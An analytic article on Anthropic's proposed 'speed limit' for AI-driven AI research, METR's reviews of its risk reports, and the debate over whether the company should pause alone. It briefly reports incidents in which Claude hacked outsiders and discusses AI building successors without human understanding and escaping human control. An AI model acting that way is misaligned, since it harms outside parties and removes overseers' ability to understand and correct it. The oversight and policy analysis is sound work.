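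The speed limit addresses the difficulty of defining which uses of AI to improve AI should be restricted. Companies have used AI for years on routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, so banning all such uses would be far too broad. At the other extreme, an AI system might build its successor without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it. A waiting period leaves the routine uses alone and gives people time to examine each new model before it contributes to the next.

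The final principle closely resembles the promise that Anthropic made in 2023 and withdrew in February 2026. The main difference is that the law would also bind Anthropic's competitors. Amodei can consistently hold that a rule is good if every company follows it but too burdensome for one company to follow alone. But the public will have neither the law nor the old promise until Congress acts.

### What Anthropic did on its own

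Amodei announced several voluntary steps in the same essay. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training on a huge body of data, from November to January at the earliest. It wanted more time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, and to improve its alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) quoted his assurance that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. He said the company would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

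Anthropic also adopted a shorter version of the proposed speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though safety and security teams can use it. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests.

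Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, wrote Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. For a company three months ahead, it would be half the lead. But a delay can cost a company a lot of its lead without slowing AI by much. Lifland estimated how far each measure would push back dangerous or economically important capabilities:

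| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities, probably a slight underestimate |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes over research | About 2 weeks until full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks until automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |

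These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement. The contrast between the first two measures is still informative. Research continues while pretraining is on hold, so most of the six weeks is not lost, but a waiting period keeps the newest model out of capabilities research with each generation.

The pause in releases may cost Anthropic revenue and keeps a dangerous model away from criminals, but it has a similar weakness, because the company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which bears more directly on self-improvement. Parekh notes that Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, so Anthropic could end them as freely as it revised the RSP. According to Constantin, the day before the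 essay appeared, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

### What METR found

METR has examined Anthropic's statements about risk several times. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited earlier research showing that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated.

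In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Limited capabilities provide less reassurance as the models improve, which is a good argument for Amodei's proposed slowdown.

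This was a fairly light review of a single document, and Anthropic could veto its publication but redacted nothing. On 15 October the company announced much deeper access. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis.

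METR's largest study appeared on 5 November, and the Associated Press reported its main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and analysed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

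The central measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

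METR was confident that growth in training computation did not explain the change. It guessed that AI's own help accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that is right, and the extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, Anthropic without AI's help would be moving at about 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the old rate. Lorica (2026) wrote in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, the evidence came mostly from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work.

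Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a sensible safety reason, but a company protecting its trade secrets would want the same redactions.

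The study does not show that Anthropic ignored its own call for a slowdown. Most of the acceleration came before 12 September, and that acceleration supports the first of Amodei's reasons for making the call. Anthropic's earlier public account is harder to defend. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of that report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and judged that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early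 warning threshold. Anthropic has since said that it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

In October Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed nine of Anthropic's actions from the past year that he thought sat badly with its professed caution. Amodei replied publicly and at length. Mowshowitz reproduced the exchange and summarised his answers:

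| Action that Calvin criticised | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Setting up a team to design its own chips | Ordinary business, begun before the call for pacing |
| Signing deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| Having Claude "lead" 26 per cent of AI development tasks | The same |
| Spending heavily on computation to speed up AI research | The same |
| Dropping the RSP's unilateral commitments to slow or stop | Necessary for flexibility |
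| Creating a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal deployment | Necessary for flexibility |
| Telling Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders came from misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals, a letter it later walked back | Could have handled it better |
| Commenting that "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have handled it better |
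| Sharing a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state AI law | Could have handled it better |

Amodei replied by listing choices that he said had cost Anthropic commercially. The company supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It put very strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed Mythos, clashed with the US Department of War, backed export controls and refused to sell to companies based in China. Amodei also cited his June policy essay, Anthropic's detailed risk reports and a contribution of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. He thought these far outweighed Calvin's examples. Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were substantial but suspected that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did.

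The two lists are compatible because they mostly cover different things. Amodei's shows that Anthropic will give up money and political favour for safety. Calvin's is largely about speed, and nothing Amodei lists in his reply, as Mowshowitz summarises it, slowed Anthropic's own capabilities research. Delaying Mythos kept a model from the public but did not stop work on the next one. The first announced measures that applied to the research itself, the training delay and the 14-day wait, came a month later. The chips and computing deals came before the call for pacing, which is only a partial defence because that computing power will speed up research for years afterwards.

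Anthropic has corrected one of the mistakes Amodei acknowledged. In his November essay, he asks for a federal law that is mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. The comment about second place is harder to dismiss as a slip, because the race to the top works better from the lead. Amodei is more careful in his footnote, where he writes that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. That leaves Anthropic room to slow down without giving up its influence.

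## Critics who say Anthropic speeds up the danger, and the replies

Amodei accepts that leading the field also accelerates it, but believes Anthropic's influence on other companies makes up for this. In the autumn of 2026, several of his former employees publicly questioned that judgment.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September. Fortune (2026) reported that he thought both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reported that he thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, partly agreed with him. The Rundown AI's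 *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reported that Hubinger considered today's models low risk and thought the company was trying its best, but said it was not clearly on track to solve alignment.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind is too damaging. Shaya Zarkesh, who had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, went further in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), writing that he left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better.

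Some current employees share these doubts. Axios reported in November that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

These accounts show that fear of the technology is common inside Anthropic. Whether the company brings the danger closer is a separate question that depends on how its work affects that of other AI developers.

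### Pressure on rivals

Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's advances speed up its competitors. According to *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of his letter, he thinks the pressure may lead OpenAI and Google to focus more on recursive self-improvement. He also thinks Anthropic may speed up Chinese AI through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

The release dates of recent models give this argument only limited support. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2 within eight days of Fable's release. Training a frontier model takes longer than that, so at most Anthropic's release hurried the launch of a model OpenAI had already built. Without Fable 5.2, the public would have had a comparable model about a week later. But OpenAI might have worked more slowly without years of competition from Anthropic, and release dates can't show whether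 it would have.

Anthropic's best evidence comes from 2022, when it held back the first Claude and OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, so the commercial race began without an Anthropic product. The race might still have been slower with one fewer competitor, especially since only a few companies can build frontier models.

The point about distillation is weaker. Chinese developers can also learn from the models of OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic refuses to sell to companies based in China. Anthropic's current pause in releasing new frontier models also limits distillation while it lasts, because outsiders need to query a model to distil it.

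### Money and staff

Anthropic's success also brings resources into the field. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that its initial public offering in November raised more than $81 billion, the most ever, and made it the first company devoted solely to AI to go public. The sum raised is about a sixth of the $500 billion in computing deals that Calvin criticised.

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse the company of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving regulation, and using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not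 a safe AI company’*, reported that the center added that Anthropic had presented recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage.

More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, but not all of them think AI is moving too fast. The signers include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the heads of several groups that campaign for a pause. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said the signers disagreed on almost everything but were all worried by a company that equates its own power with the common good.

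In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described two views of AI that help explain this alliance. He wrote that people who expect AI to be as big a change as the internet or the industrial revolution naturally object to a small group in one country controlling it, while people who expect superintelligence within three years are appalled that others who share this belief are still building it at full speed. Only the second objection is about acceleration, so the number of signatures is poor evidence that Anthropic brings the danger closer.

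Anthropic can reply that investors would otherwise have bought shares in its competitors, which is probably true of much of the money. But no other company devoted solely to AI was on the stock market, so some of the $81 billion may not have gone into AI otherwise.

The same reply works less well for staff. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most early employees came from the AI safety community and that the company now has more than 5,000 people. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices. Without Anthropic, some of them would presumably have worked at other AI companies they had turned down, but others might never have helped build frontier models. Zarkesh joined largely because he believed in Anthropic's mission, and his first job was research on training models to use computers.

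Before leaving the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worried that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the safety community's talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company. He saw some benefit in having many colleagues with the same concerns, but admitted that by joining he was adding to the problem.

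### The belief that Anthropic must lead

Zarkesh's most original argument is that Anthropic's good intentions affect its judgment. If its staff think they are more likely than their competitors to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep the company ahead. Any safety measure that would lose them their lead then seems morally harmful as well as bad for business. Zarkesh found it disturbing that Anthropic needed such a strong case before it would risk falling behind.

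He thinks this explains how the company's strategy changed. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see advancing it as desirable.

The belief may also make Anthropic too suspicious of its rivals. Zarkesh's example is OpenAI's decision to publish data on its models' prediction errors during pretraining. He thinks Anthropic was inclined to see this as a competitive tactic when it could have been a sincere attempt at cooperation. If OpenAI were serious about safety, Anthropic would have to reconsider whether its own acceleration was doing any good. Zarkesh also argues that the company's hard line on China and on its competitors makes agreements to slow down harder to reach.

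Anthropic holds that democracies should lead in AI so that authoritarian governments do not set the rules, but it has also supported cooperation. Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan joined more than 1,000 AI workers in calling for an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI. Amodei has also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Benton sees antitrust law as a different obstacle, because companies that agreed to restrain themselves together would risk breaking it.

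The belief in leading is only one obstacle to agreement, but it matters because Anthropic's case for competing relies on its rivals being less careful, and the company has an interest in continuing to believe they are. Zarkesh says he did not realise how much such reasoning had shaped his own views until he left.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Soares accepts that racing more safely than others might be defensible, saying he is not confident what the right course is in such dire circumstances. But he argues that anyone who takes on building superintelligence has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change them. He published this on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei proposed legislation that would slow every American developer. That proposal meets part of his demand, but a company that took the duty as seriously as Soares does would probably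 put political work ahead of its next model.

### The case for staying in the race

Carlsmith's defence of Anthropic is perhaps the most persuasive because he concedes so much to its critics. He thinks AI has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future, that no company has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. In his view, the benefits of AI do not justify building superintelligence with today's knowledge, and the only viable justification is that somebody else may build it anyway.

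Given that possibility, he feels worse about a world without Anthropic than a world with it. A frontier company can set an example in testing for danger, share credible evidence of it and support regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He thinks this outweighs its contribution to the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks Anthropic may one day need to drop out of the race alone and turn to advocacy and published alignment research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

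Amodei is more optimistic. He says the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that carefully built systems will be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. On this view, a world with several developers is safer if one of them is careful and strong.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks the strategy is deeply flawed but first sets out what can be said for it. CA23 describes Anthropic as racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause and use its lead for alignment research, before letting AI finish improving itself and gambling on a "pivotal act", usually understood as a single step that decisively changes the situation, such as preventing anyone else from building dangerous AI. CA23 says that few other groups have laid out a complete plan and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing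 policy. CA23 also says that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that its models are better behaved than OpenAI's.

The weak point is the size of Anthropic's lead. CA23 expects Anthropic to have a usable lead of less than a month, and the near-tie between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra makes that plausible for public models. The argument from political influence works without a lead, as long as Anthropic is commercially important enough for governments to listen to it. But that importance also gives Anthropic more to lose from strict rules, and Carlsmith acknowledges that AI companies have strong incentives to resist restraint.

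### Which months does Anthropic use up?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that Anthropic brings dangerous AI forward by six months but gains a three-month lead, all of which it spends on safety. Suppose also that a month of safety work on nearly dangerous models is worth three months of work on earlier, weaker ones. Measured in early months, the lead is worth 3 × 3 = 9. The cost depends on which six months the world loses:

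| Months lost | Value of the lead | Value of the lost time | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six early months | 9 | 6 × 1 = 6 | Gain of 3 |
| Six late months | 9 | 6 × 3 = 18 | Loss of 9 |
| Four early and two late | 9 | 4 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 10 | Loss of 1 |

With these numbers, Anthropic does net harm if more than a quarter of the lost time is late. If its lead is only one month, it does net harm even if all the lost time is early, because the lead is worth 3 and the lost time 6.

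The first row corresponds to Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. If he is right, any acceleration Anthropic caused around that time did little harm.

Critics reply that early acceleration also uses up valuable time later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, counts the loss of valuable time among the key arguments for stopping. A single jump in 2023 would shorten only the period of weak models. But if Anthropic's success permanently increased investment, the field would move faster through the later period too. In the third row, the world would otherwise have spent 24 months on early models and 12 on nearly dangerous ones. If Anthropic makes progress a fifth faster throughout, those periods shrink to 20 and 10 months.

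A lasting increase in the pace of AI development seems more likely, since money raised after one successful model pays for the computing power for the next. Extra time early on also matters more to governments than to alignment researchers. Congress could have used more time in 2023, even if that year's models taught researchers little.

Amodei's argument is therefore a reasonable defence of a brief push in 2023 but a poor defence of sustained acceleration. By his own account, the valuable months have now arrived, so any speed Anthropic adds today takes away valuable time. This is consistent with his call for a slower pace, and it means that what the company has done since September matters more than what it did in 2023.

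### Stopping alone

If these months are so valuable, Anthropic could try to save some by stopping on its own. The blogger Scott Alexander argued against this in *Against SURA*, published in autumn 2026. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the view that companies worried about alignment must stop whether or not others do, that their employees should resign, and that worried countries should restrict AI even if other countries race on.

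Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it probably will not happen, and that many of the futures in which humanity survives come from Plan C, his name for everything else. As Buterin summarises Plan C, the companies most concerned about alignment widen their lead, pause together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, and make one system as safe as they can. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. Alexander objects that SURA removes these companies from the race and so ruins Plan C.

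Mowshowitz agrees with what he calls Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause may fail and people should prepare for this. But he doubts that a little more pressure to stop would harm Plan C, and he thinks researchers who resign and raise the alarm clearly have an effect. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace four days after Coxon resigned, which fits this view, though the hacking incidents and faster progress gave Amodei other reasons. Mowshowitz also thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

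Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the organisation Resolution and a signer of the November statement, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the case for a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. The company would define the pause by its own teams and projects, which is easier than negotiating a definition for the whole industry. It would move the affected staff to alignment and products, and resume training if the pause did not lead others to stop.

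Irving argues that it is no easier to get companies to promise a pause on condition that others join, because a company would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do.

The disagreement between Alexander and Irving is partly about probabilities. Let *R* be the risk of catastrophe if Anthropic keeps competing, *F* the risk if it stops and nobody follows, *H* the risk if its example leads to a general halt, and *p* the probability that it does. Stopping lowers the risk if:

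*p* · *H* + (1 − *p*) · *F* < *R*

Suppose, again for illustration, that *R* is 20 per cent, *F* is 25 per cent and *H* is 5 per cent. Stopping permanently is then worthwhile only if it has more than a 25 per cent chance of causing a general halt. Anthropic loses less ground if it can resume after a failed pause. If that lowers *F* to 21 per cent, the necessary chance falls to about 6 per cent.

Alexander's position therefore depends on Anthropic being much safer than whoever would replace it, and on other companies being unlikely to follow its example. Anthropic must also have a lead at the critical moment and use it for safety. Irving's proposal works only if rivals or governments notice a temporary pause and respond to it, and if Anthropic can restart without losing much. People who want companies to stop for good must either have a better chance of persuading others or believe that Plan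 C is nearly hopeless anyway. Some of them think building such a technology is wrong whatever the probabilities.

Buterin objects to Plan C mainly on moral grounds, with what he calls medium confidence. He applies a test he learned from Alexander's own essays, which is to treat people in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He argues that Plan C fails this test because any group can decide that it is "the good guys" and accelerate for that reason. He sees little practical difference between Plan C and openly nationalistic calls for America to win. His argument holds only if other developers have a comparable claim to good intentions, or at least if Anthropic cannot tell that they don't.

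Alexander replied that he favours a mutual pause first and a pause among the more careful companies second. If both fail, he does not think the better side should surrender, just as he would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting, or one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) answered with a case in which drug cartels plan to overthrow Mexico's government and a militia plans to do it first, promising to restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest it.

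A Ukrainian victory would not endanger Ukrainians in the way that defeat would, but an AI company can win the race and still lose control of what it has built. Alexander's comparisons work only if a careful winner greatly reduces that danger, which in the formula means that *F* is well above *R*. If the two are nearly equal, Anthropic gives up little safety by stopping, so even a small chance that others will follow justifies stopping.
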